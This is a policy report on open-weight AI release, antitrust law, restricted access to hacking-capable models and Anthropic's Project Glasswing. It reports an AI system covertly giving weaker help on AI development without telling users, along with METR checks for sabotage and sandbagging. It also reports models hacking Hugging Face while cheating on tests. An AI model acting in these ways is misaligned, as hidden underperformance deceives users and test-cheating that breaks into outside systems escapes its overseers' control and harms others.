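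Some of this research could make open release safer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which developers removed text about biological hazards before training. The resulting model was over ten times more resistant to learning the hazardous material through fine-tuning than models protected only after training. Attempts to make a finished model forget such material have done worse. The best of these methods withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning when outside testers attacked it.

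These results are good evidence that researchers need open-weight models, but weaker evidence that they need the most powerful ones. The Olmo and Qwen models in the steering experiment have between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and hardly anyone proposes to restrict models of that size. The scientific benefit of releasing a dangerous model is limited to what researchers could not learn from a weaker one. That could be a lot, since some behaviours may appear only in very capable systems.

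### The open letter of July 2026

Technology companies argued that openness makes AI safer in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the open letter of 24 July, which came out a week after Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3. They said that many researchers and developers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and build safeguards, whereas a closed model may fail without outsiders noticing. That month OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face while trying to cheat on internal tests. The letter's main comparison was with open-source software, which now runs most of the internet.

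It also warned that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", parts whose failure brings down everything that depends on them. This is right about supply. If a provider goes offline, or a government orders it to withdraw a model, every customer loses access at once, while people who have downloaded a model can keep running it. The argument is weaker for undetected flaws, because thousands of businesses may build on the same open-weight model and share its flaws. Having several independently trained models would help with this, whether they were open or closed.

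The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argued that defenders need models about as capable as the attackers', but Amodei disputed this in his reply. They asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and give researchers and start-ups more access to computing, but did not promise to release anything themselves.

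Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and OpenAI all signed, along with hundreds of smaller firms and a few non-profits such as EleutherAI, which trains open models for research. No university signed. Many signatories would gain from a supply of free models. Shepard (2026) notes in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that wider adoption of AI sells more of Nvidia's chips. Forlini (2026) adds in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that the largest AI labs are trying to depend less on Nvidia, so users of open models could become its main customers. Replit sells services built on other companies' models, and its head of AI told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure".

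OpenAI's interest is less obvious, since it keeps its strongest models closed. Forlini suggests that OpenAI fears officials deciding which models companies may offer. It may also have worried about its reputation. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, notes that OpenAI and Google signed only after coverage had focused on their absence. These motives don't refute the argument about scrutiny, but the number of signatures adds little support for it.

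Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* makes a narrower case for outside scrutiny. Anthropic gave only a few partners access to its Mythos model when it was announced, so others had to take the company's word about how dangerous it was. The newsletter argues that the world cannot keep relying on one private company to determine whether essential infrastructure is secure, and that open models of nearly the same strength would make the danger easier to assess. But it concedes that releasing weights might become hard to justify above a certain level of hacking ability.

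### Cryptography and the Corson report

American cryptographers had a similar dispute with their government in the 1970s, as Wallerstein (1982) recounts in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*. In 1977 an engineering society planned a symposium with several important papers on new encryption methods. A member of the society wrote to warn that presenting them might break arms export law. He turned out to work for the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, but a Senate committee found that he had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead, but professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing.

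The following year the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, to keep an encryption device he had invented secret. He faced up to two years in prison if he described it to anyone except federal agents. The office gave no reason and no end date, and it withdrew the order after protests. In 1980 the NSA told the National Science Foundation that publishing the likely results of two research proposals would seriously harm national security. The proposals came from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of RSA, an encryption method that later protected much of the world's online commerce. The foundation funded both, but it initially required Adleman to give it up to sixty days to review sensitive results before publication.

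Researchers and the NSA eventually settled on voluntary review. Authors could send papers to the agency when they submitted them to journals, and could ignore its advice. By 1982 the agency had handled about 46 papers and objected to two, and in both cases everyone was satisfied with the outcome. Davida, who sat on the committee that designed the scheme, dissented because he thought it could be a first step toward compulsory control. The NSA was not fully content either, because it feared that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through.

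The NSA had good reason to want secrecy, because foreign governments could use published methods to make their messages harder to read. But companies also needed strong encryption, and Wallerstein notes that too much secrecy could have damaged national security by leaving them exposed. Publication also improves encryption, since cryptographers come to trust a method after many people have tried and failed to break it.

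Voluntary review of cryptography papers worked in unusual conditions. The field had a few dozen researchers publishing fewer than a hundred papers a year, and the NSA, which reviewed the papers, understood the subject as well as they did. AI research is far larger, and much of it takes place outside the United States. The dispute was also about papers, and nobody was asking the NSA to release its code-breaking machines, so this precedent supports publishing methods more than publishing weights.

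Also in 1982, a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, examined whether open science was helping the Soviet military. Its report, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), found that much American technology was reaching the Soviet Union, sometimes with serious consequences. However, nobody showed the panel a documented case of open scientific communication directly causing a critical loss. More technology leaked through equipment purchases, spying and illegal trade. The panel preferred "security by accomplishment" to security by secrecy, meaning the country should stay ahead by doing better research. As an example, it said that the free circulation of information about transistors in the early 1950s had helped America to lead in electronics.

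The panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless it met all four of these conditions. The technology had to be developing rapidly, with little time between basic science and application. It had to have direct military uses, or be dual-use and involve production techniques. Its transfer had to give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term. And the United States had to be the only source, apart from friendly countries with equally secure controls. In 1985 President Reagan directed that federally funded research be either classified or unrestricted, according to *Security versus Openness* in Issues in Science and Technology.

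With China in place of the Soviet Union, much advanced AI research plausibly meets the first three conditions. Most of it fails the last one, because Chinese companies publish strong models of their own. The exceptions would be techniques that only the leading American laboratories know. The panel was less liberal about such techniques than its reputation suggests. In the National Academies report, it distinguished scientific results from practical know-how, especially the "recipe" for making a product, and considered know-how sometimes as important to protect as weapons. Releasing weights goes further than sharing a recipe, because weights are the finished product. The panel was also reassured that Soviet weapons designers were slow to adopt new science, but a downloaded model can be used without that step.

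### Weights without data or methods

Many open-weight models fall well short of open science. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) praises open models for making replication possible but acknowledges that nobody can reproduce the training without the data and code. Michaelov and colleagues point out a more common problem. A model's test score is a poor measure of its ability if the questions were in its training data, and outsiders usually can't check whether they were without access to that data.

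*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers on how much they disclose about their data, computing, models and effects on society. The average was about 41 out of 100, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data. Two open developers, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81, but the three most influential open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30. The index's group averages imply that Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, whose leading models were closed, averaged around 40. So a developer can publish weights and still disclose less than its closed competitors.

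Publishing training methods is a separate choice from releasing weights, with different benefits and risks. A good paper on training explains why a model works, but a wealthy rival can also use it to build another. Researchers can examine released weights and ordinary users can run them, but the weights don't reveal how the developer made them.

Merton's norm that scientists should share their findings applies better to methods than to a model's weights, which are more like an instrument. Astronomers publish what they see through a telescope without giving the telescope away, but they often let colleagues book time on it.

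### Who looks, and who can repair

The argument from scrutiny assumes that enough capable people will examine an open model. Open-source software does not always get this attention. In 2014 researchers announced Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, a program that protected a large share of the world's websites. The flaw had gone unnoticed for about two years even though the program's code was public.

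Models are harder to inspect than code, because a programmer can read a faulty line but nobody can read billions of numerical weights in that way. Running the largest models is also expensive. The newsletter Interconnects roughly estimated that a model the size of Mythos would need about a hundred advanced chips, costing $10,000 a day. It argued that far fewer people could run such a model than could download it, though it granted that many still could. The same cost would keep out many university researchers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, made the same point about data and computing in its review of the case for open models, and added that anyone who finds a flaw can exploit it instead of reporting it.

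The other difficulty is repairing flaws once they are found. After Heartbleed, programmers wrote a fix and websites installed it. People who find a flaw in an open-weight model can fine-tune their own copy or put a filter around it, and the developer can publish a better version, but someone who wants the flaw can keep the old copy. Scrutiny therefore mainly helps honest users, who will install a repair, and does little to stop deliberate misuse. Developers can also learn from the flaws outsiders find when building their next model.

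### Research access without release

Outsiders might get many of the same benefits by studying a model on someone else's computers. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and its European counterpart, eDIF, already let researchers work with the internals of large models for free, and Michaelov and colleagues recommend both. However, these services host open-weight models, so they solve the problem of cost but don't give researchers access to closed models.

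Developers of closed models decide who gets access and how much. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says outside examiners can often only send requests and read answers, like any customer. The American and British government institutes, CAISI and AISI, have had deeper access when testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and the non-profits METR and Apollo Research have run pilot projects with companies. But access to model internals, training data and source code remains very limited.

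The obstacle is only partly technical. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers let evaluators read a model's internal activity and fine-tune it through an interface, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Evaluators could also work at the developer's offices. If the developer also kept old versions available, either arrangement could allow most of the experiments described above at much less risk than publishing the weights.

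Neither would make the examiners independent. A developer that controls access can turn away a critic, end a project or demand to approve the results. Merton's explanation of scientists' honesty depended on rivals being free to check each other's work. Research access would be a better substitute for open weights if someone other than the developer chose the researchers and they could publish their findings, with a short delay for dangerous details.

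## The case against restriction from competition policy

A developer that controls who can use its model can refuse competitors as well as critics. Many businesses build their products on models from companies that sell rival products, so a decision to withhold a model can affect which of those businesses survive. The economists Fiona Scott Morton and Susan Athey, quoted in Bologa's *AI Antitrust* (2026), warn that market power in AI does "a double harm", because displaced workers earn less while AI costs more.

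A company that keeps a model from others because it sincerely believes the model is dangerous can still end up with fewer rivals, so critics who make this argument don't have to show that developers are lying about danger.

### How withholding weakens competitors

A company can weaken a rival by denying it something it needs. Windsurf sells a programming assistant that runs on other companies' models. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for about $3 billion, Anthropic cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3 models. Windsurf's chief executive complained that the company had less than five days' notice, according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf's access to Claude*. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that the reported purchase was the main reason. "It would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said, as quoted in The Decoder's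 *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing power.

Selective access also gives the chosen customers a head start. The American Bazaar reported that Windsurf did not get direct access to Claude 4 at launch, while its competitors Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have it. Windsurf's customers could still use Claude Sonnet 4 if they supplied their own access key from Anthropic, but programmers who wanted the newest model without that extra step had a reason to switch. OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Cognition, the maker of Devin, bought Windsurf instead and announced that Windsurf had full access to Claude again. Early-access schemes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing can put the companies they leave out at the same disadvantage.

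A supplier can also favour its own products. Anthropic's Claude Code competes with Windsurf, so every customer who left Windsurf was a possible customer for Claude Code, though Kaplan did not give this as a reason for cutting Windsurf off. A developer in this position can achieve much the same effect without cutting competitors off, by charging them more, limiting their usage, or giving them new versions late.

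Developers commonly forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones. In August 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had broken this rule before it launched GPT-5. *AI providers have already used their control over access* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a post written by ChatGPT-6, recounts the case and notes that OpenAI kept its service available to Anthropic. The rule helps to prevent distillation, but it also covers ordinary engineering. A model that writes good code can help with almost any software, including the software that trains other models. If the best maker of machine tools forbade its customers to make machine tools, its competitors would have to work with worse equipment.

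Anthropic went further with Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. One paragraph in the model's 319-page safety document disclosed that Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker help with developing leading AI models, such as work on training systems or AI chip design, without telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the details. Anthropic would weaken the answers by altering the user's request, steering the model's internal activity or fine-tuning a small part of it. It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its stated reason was that recent models can speed up their own development. When users asked about hacking or biology, however, Fable 5 openly passed them to a less powerful model.

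AI researchers protested within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, as saying the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety "has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would go on using its best model for its own research while sabotaging anyone else who tried to do the same. The next day Anthropic apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the limits visible, but it did not remove them.

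The figure of 0.03% is a poor guide to the effect on competition, because the few users affected are the ones most likely to build a rival model. Hiding the limits made them more harmful, because a customer who gets an open refusal can go to another supplier, while one who gets subtly bad advice may blame their own design and lose months. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, from Interconnects, a newsletter that favours open models, makes the same distinction. It describes the visible filters as frustrating but something Anthropic was entitled to use, and the hidden limits as the damaging part.

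Making the limits visible did not answer Howard's objection. If the danger is that AI speeds up AI development, Anthropic's own use of the model adds to it. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed similar limits in Claude Fable 5.2. According to Hetzscholdt, the company had kept the model at roughly the level of an earlier one in areas such as software for AI chips. The non-profit METR checked the model's work on AI research tasks for hidden sabotage. It found frequent refusals on a handful of tasks but no meaningful sign of deliberate underperformance, though its methods could have missed a subtle case.

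Safety rules can also protect large companies from smaller competitors, because much of the cost of complying is the same for every company. Suppose the law required $5 million of tests for each model. A company with revenue of $10 billion a year would spend 0.05% of it on testing one model, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend 25%. Legal uncertainty also puts start-ups at a disadvantage. Just Security points out that they have less money for the legal reviews they would need before working with other companies on security.

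These costs give large companies a reason to ask for regulation. Critics call the result *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading lab let outside evaluators work on its premises with access like an employee's, that labs in democratic countries commit to common rules, and that the United States coordinate with China. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he says but argues that all three proposals benefit Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and already did much of what it wanted the law to require of others.

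Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would stay independent, because they would work beside people who earn several times as much for similar work and would eventually apply to join them. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of the energy company Enron before Enron's fraud came to light. Bank supervisors also work inside the companies they watch, but the government requires banks to accept them and can impose heavy fines.

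This is a good argument against letting labs supervise themselves, but it doesn't count against government inspectors with legal powers. The argument from cost is weaker for the most advanced models, since a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can afford $5 million for tests. It is stronger for small developers and people who fine-tune open-weight models, but legislators can exempt them. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

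### When the law requires a company to supply

American law rarely forces a company to deal with a competitor. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, forbids companies to monopolise a market, but they may keep a monopoly won with a better product. The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). Verizon owned the local telephone network in New York, and a 1996 law required it to share the network with rivals. A customer of AT&T, one of those rivals, sued, alleging that Verizon had filled the rivals' orders late or not at all. Regulators had already penalised Verizon, and the Court decided that the company had broken no antitrust duty.

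Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that forced sharing can discourage both the monopolist and its rivals from investing. It also makes judges set prices and terms, which they do badly, and brings competitors together to negotiate, which can lead to collusion.

Scalia distinguished *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the Court had upheld a verdict against a company that owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado. For years the company had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It then cancelled the ticket and refused to sell lift passes to its rival even at full retail price. Since it was giving up sales, the jury could infer that it wanted to damage the rival. Scalia placed this case "at or near the outer boundary" of the law. He also cited *Otter Tail* (1973), in which a power company transmitted electricity for some customers but refused the same service to others. Unlike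 these two companies, Verizon had never chosen to sell what its rivals wanted.

Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf resembles *Aspen Skiing* in one way, because Anthropic ended a voluntary arrangement while still selling the same models to others. But Anthropic could cite its shortage of computing power as a reason for doing so. Windsurf could also buy models from OpenAI and Google, so a court would probably not find that Anthropic had a monopoly.

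Suppose a developer sells a strong model to three large banks, which use it to detect fraud and find flaws in their software, and refuses a fourth bank that offers the same price. The fourth bank could argue that the developer already sells the product, as in *Otter Tail*, and that a court could apply the existing price. It would probably still lose, because it would have to prove the developer's monopoly power, which is difficult while other models are nearly as capable. The developer also doesn't run a bank, so it has little to gain from weakening one, whereas the companies that refused to deal in *Aspen Skiing* and *Otter Tail* were protecting themselves from competitors.

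The fourth bank would have a better case if the other three had helped to decide who got the model. Scalia noted in a footnote that exclusion by a group raises greater concerns than a refusal by one company. Group exclusion is also easier to remedy, because a court can order the group to admit the outsider on equal terms.

European law is stricter with dominant companies. The traditional test comes from *Bronner* (1998), in which a small Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice held that such a refusal is an abuse only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the company requesting access, it has no objective justification, and the service is indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute. The publisher could deliver its paper by post or sell it in shops and kiosks, so the network was not indispensable. Under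 this test the fourth bank would need to show that it could not carry on its business without the model, which few banks could do.

The Court of Justice of the EU made an exception in the Android Auto case, summarised in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025). Android Auto is Google's system for showing phone apps on a car's screen. The energy company Enel asked Google to make it work with JuicePass, an app for finding and reserving charging stations. Google refused, and the Italian competition authority fined it more than €102 million. The Court ruled that when a dominant company has built a platform for outsiders to use, refusing access can be an abuse even when access isn't indispensable. It is enough that access would make the outsider's app more attractive to consumers, even if the app's maker goes on growing without it.

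Google had said it had no *template*, or standard design, for apps of this kind. The Court accepted this as a justification only if creating a template would endanger the platform's security or integrity, or would be technically impossible. Otherwise Google had to create one within a reasonable time, and could charge for it where appropriate. Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) explains that a dominant platform may therefore have to build something that does not yet exist.

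Italy's highest administrative court applied the ruling in October 2025 and found that Google had no real justification. According to Conventus Law, the court noted that Google had kept JuicePass off the platform throughout 2020 and in early 2021, when electric car sales were growing strongly, and that this probably limited Enel's chance to build a user base. The court upheld the finding of abuse but ordered the authority to recalculate the fine. The judges thus recognised that a delay of little more than a year can do lasting harm in a new market, which is the main objection to giving chosen customers a head start.

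Courts may not extend this ruling from apps to AI models. But a developer that sells hosted access to outside businesses looks more like Google than like the owner of a newspaper delivery network. If such a developer were dominant, the fourth bank would have to show that access to the model would make the bank's services more attractive and that the refusal could hold back competition. The EU treaty also lists as an example of abuse treating equivalent customers unequally in a way that puts some of them at a competitive disadvantage. This describes the bank's complaint more directly.

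The developer would probably answer that a strong model is dangerous if customers are careless with it. The Android Auto judgment supports this only in part, because the Court referred to the security of the platform itself. The developer could argue that a badly protected bank might let hackers into the developer's systems. It is less clear whether it could also refuse a bank because someone might use the model to harm other people. In either case, it would have to explain why it supplies three other banks despite the same risk. A published security standard that any bank could meet would be a much better defence than a private list of favoured customers.

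### Agreements between rivals to hold models back

Agreements between rivals face stricter rules. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most of them by the *rule of reason*, weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. But courts treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are usually in this category, and a joint decision to delay new models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

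In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause its development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against such a deal. The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) assessed four designs that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had proposed for pausing work after a model fails a test for dangerous abilities.

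| Design | How it works | Antitrust risk in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to stop certain work when one of their models fails | High, because a court could treat it as an illegal limit on output |
| Shared auditor | Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them to stop when one model fails | Lower, but one developer's failure still restricts the others |
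| Legal requirement | A law or regulator orders the pause | None, because the developers are obeying the law |

A pause works best if developers commit to it, notify each other, check that everyone has stopped and punish anyone who cheats. Felstead observes that these same features would prove an agreement in court.

Safety might not be a valid defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to bid competitively, arguing that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The U.S. Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In its view, Congress had already decided that competition is good, and a defendant cannot ask judges to decide otherwise for one profession.

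AI developers might do better in court than the engineers did. The association's ban covered every project, simple or complex, and rested on the assumption that competition itself was the problem. Labs could limit their agreement to models that fail a particular test, and argue that those models are dangerous whether or not anyone competes to sell them. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient where the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside the agreement. But a company would first have to risk years of litigation and having to pay damages of three times the loss.

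*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 paper, had already cited the engineers' case in discussing cooperation between AI labs. It concluded that joint work could benefit consumers if the labs had the right antitrust procedures, but warned against using joint work as cover for practices that harm consumers. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield looked mainly at European law in a 2021 article, *AI & Antitrust*. They found that some forms of cooperation, unless carefully designed, could conflict with Article 101 of the EU treaty, which bans anticompetitive agreements.

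Labs can do a lot together without withholding anything. Felstead expects that most joint safety testing and sharing of incident reports would survive a legal challenge. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 guarantees that joint research ventures are judged under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss. But it excludes agreements that restrict how members market or distribute their products, so it probably wouldn't protect a joint decision to withhold a model. Even so, the lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the public debate suggests.

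In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow down. Amodei had written that labs would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate their pace, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said OpenAI would not wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers. The consumers will have to prove an actual agreement. American courts do not infer one merely because competitors behave alike, so executives who separately praise the same idea may not have broken the law.

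Congress could remove the uncertainty. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill by the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks, would let companies agree to delay or limit the release, use or training of AI to reduce certain security risks. These include help with biological or cyber weapons, loss of human control, and theft or distillation by hostile states. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing beforehand. If sued, they would have to prove they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. A House version, introduced on 23 July, has five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). Senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to that year's defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators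 sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

The bill's list of risks leaves out job losses and market disruption, so labs could not use it to withhold the office-work model described earlier merely because the model would upset the economy. But they could cite the danger that a hostile state would steal the model, if the theft would seriously threaten national security, and that reason might apply to many valuable models.

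The bill has other weaknesses for competition. Companies need only notify the government and do not have to wait for its approval. The bill's protection for sharing information explicitly excludes price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts, but the bill has no such exclusion for agreements to delay models. The requirement to act almost entirely for security should rule out most of these abuses, but someone would still have to detect them. The Justice Department would have to keep the companies' notices secret, so customers and smaller rivals might never learn that several labs had agreed to keep a model from them. The bill also sets no time limit, whereas Felstead had suggested protecting only pauses that developers agree on through a transparent, time-limited process that others can review.

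Opponents think a wider antitrust exemption would favour the largest companies. AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for one, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse". Business groups have not settled whether one is needed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether a joint slowdown needs special protection or whether existing law can already recognise genuine safety cooperation.

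### What exclusivity pays for

Developers can reply that without some exclusivity, nobody would pay for the research. Bostrom traces this argument to the economists Joseph Schumpeter and Kenneth Arrow. Ideas are expensive to find but cheap to copy, so an inventor earns little if competitors can copy the idea immediately. A temporary monopoly makes the product more expensive for a while but gives companies a reason to invent the next one. Scalia made the same argument in *Trinko*, writing that the chance to charge monopoly prices "at least for a short period" encourages people to take risks.

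Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop, and users would gain $4 billion a year if everyone could use it for what it costs to run. Suppose also that demand falls steadily as the price rises. A developer with sole control then earns the most by charging a price that yields $2 billion a year in profit. Users gain $1 billion, and the remaining $1 billion is lost because some people who would have paid the running cost won't pay the monopoly price.

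At that rate the developer recovers its costs in six months, and the public loses $500 million in benefits. If only one such project in three succeeds, investors need eighteen months of exclusivity to cover the failures, and the loss is $1.5 billion. The public still comes out ahead if the model would not exist otherwise. But each year of exclusivity beyond that costs users another $1 billion in lost benefits, on top of the higher price, and gives the developer more than it needed to justify investing.

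Monopoly can also weaken a company's incentive to innovate. Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a secure monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because part of the new profit only replaces profit it was already making. Bostrom adds that companies have other reasons to invest in open research. They may learn skills they need to keep up with the field, have a short lead before others copy them, or sell something else, such as technical support, that becomes more valuable. Talented researchers also like employers who let them publish.

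Bostrom concluded that no general answer is possible. Greater openness might still leave people better off if it slowed research slightly, because more of them could use the results cheaply, but a large slowdown would probably outweigh that gain. He was more optimistic about a single developer choosing to be more open than about a rule making all developers more open, because the rule would reduce every developer's expected earnings.

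The need to reward investment justifies some restrictions much better than others. It is a good reason to keep weights private and charge for hosted access, since it is hard to make money from a model that anyone can download for free, but a poor reason to refuse a willing customer, whose payments would help fund the research. A customer who builds a rival model may cost the developer more later than they pay now, but competition law exists partly to stop dominant companies from protecting themselves by refusing such customers. In the Android Auto case, the Court of Justice of the EU similarly decided that the need to reward investment did not justify applying the strict *Bronner* test when a company had built its platform for others to use.

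### Competition inquiries in late 2026

Regulators have so far paid more attention to chips and distribution than to developers that withhold models. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission is reportedly investigating Arm, which licenses processor designs and now also competes in data-centre chips, according to Bologa. The Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of the model-sharing site Hugging Face could close off an important distribution channel or tie developers to Nvidia's chips and software. In December 2024, the two agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and they are now asking the public whether to issue new guidance.

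The Hugging Face deal shows that publishing weights doesn't remove every point of control. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open to other companies' hardware, and EU regulators are examining that promise. Ten civil society groups have asked European authorities to investigate the purchase, because Europe could stop depending on a few companies' models and end up depending on one company's chips.

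Hugging Face's revenue of about $150 million a year would normally be too low to trigger an EU merger review. Nvidia has challenged the EU's power to review the purchase of another small company, Israel's Run:ai, and the EU's Court of Justice is due to rule on 16 December. If Nvidia wins, regulators may find it harder to examine large AI companies' purchases of small ones.

The European Commission has also dealt with a case closer to refusal to supply. After Meta changed the terms on which businesses can connect to WhatsApp, the Commission ordered it to restore access for rival AI assistants while the investigation continues, Hetzscholdt reports. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search in October 2025, which lets the regulator impose rules on Google's conduct. The decision covers the AI-written answers in Google's search results but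 not its Gemini assistant.

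## Restricted releases in 2026 and who decided on access

While competition regulators were mostly looking at chips and distribution, AI companies and the US government were already deciding, sometimes customer by customer, who could use the strongest models. They usually justified these decisions as a way to help cyber defenders. A model that finds software flaws helps both the software's maintainers and anyone who wants to break into it. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers may exploit a flaw before maintainers have found it, fixed it and got users to install the fix. If maintainers get the model first, they can fix many of the flaws before attackers have a comparable model. The developer can then widen access gradually.

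This position assumes that secrecy won't last. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other companies would have models with similar hacking ability within six to twelve months, and might release them without safeguards. A restriction therefore only has to last long enough for people to fix the software flaws. The idea is better suited to software, where a fix can take days or weeks, than to biology.

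Companies or the government restricted access in five cases in 2026.

| Restriction | Who could use the models | Who decided | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, from 7 April | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | Anthropic | Anthropic released a filtered successor to the public on 9 June, but still restricts the strongest hacking abilities |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber, from 14 April | Verified security workers | OpenAI | OpenAI extended the scheme to later models |
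| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from 12 June | No customers at first | US Commerce Department | The department lifted its controls on 30 June |
| GPT-5.6, from 26 June | 20 partners at first | White House offices and OpenAI | OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July |
| New Anthropic models, announced on 30 November | Nobody through general release | Anthropic | Anthropic had announced no end by early December |

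### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and had no plans to release it generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

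Anthropic chose who could use the model. It named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They would use it to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

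On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more members of Project Glasswing in over fifteen countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose organizations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet its security requirements. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

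The public got a model of this class after nine weeks, on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. These include *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look like help with an attack. From then on Anthropic restricted certain abilities instead of a whole model, so anyone could use the underlying model to write a program but only selected partners could use it to build an attack.

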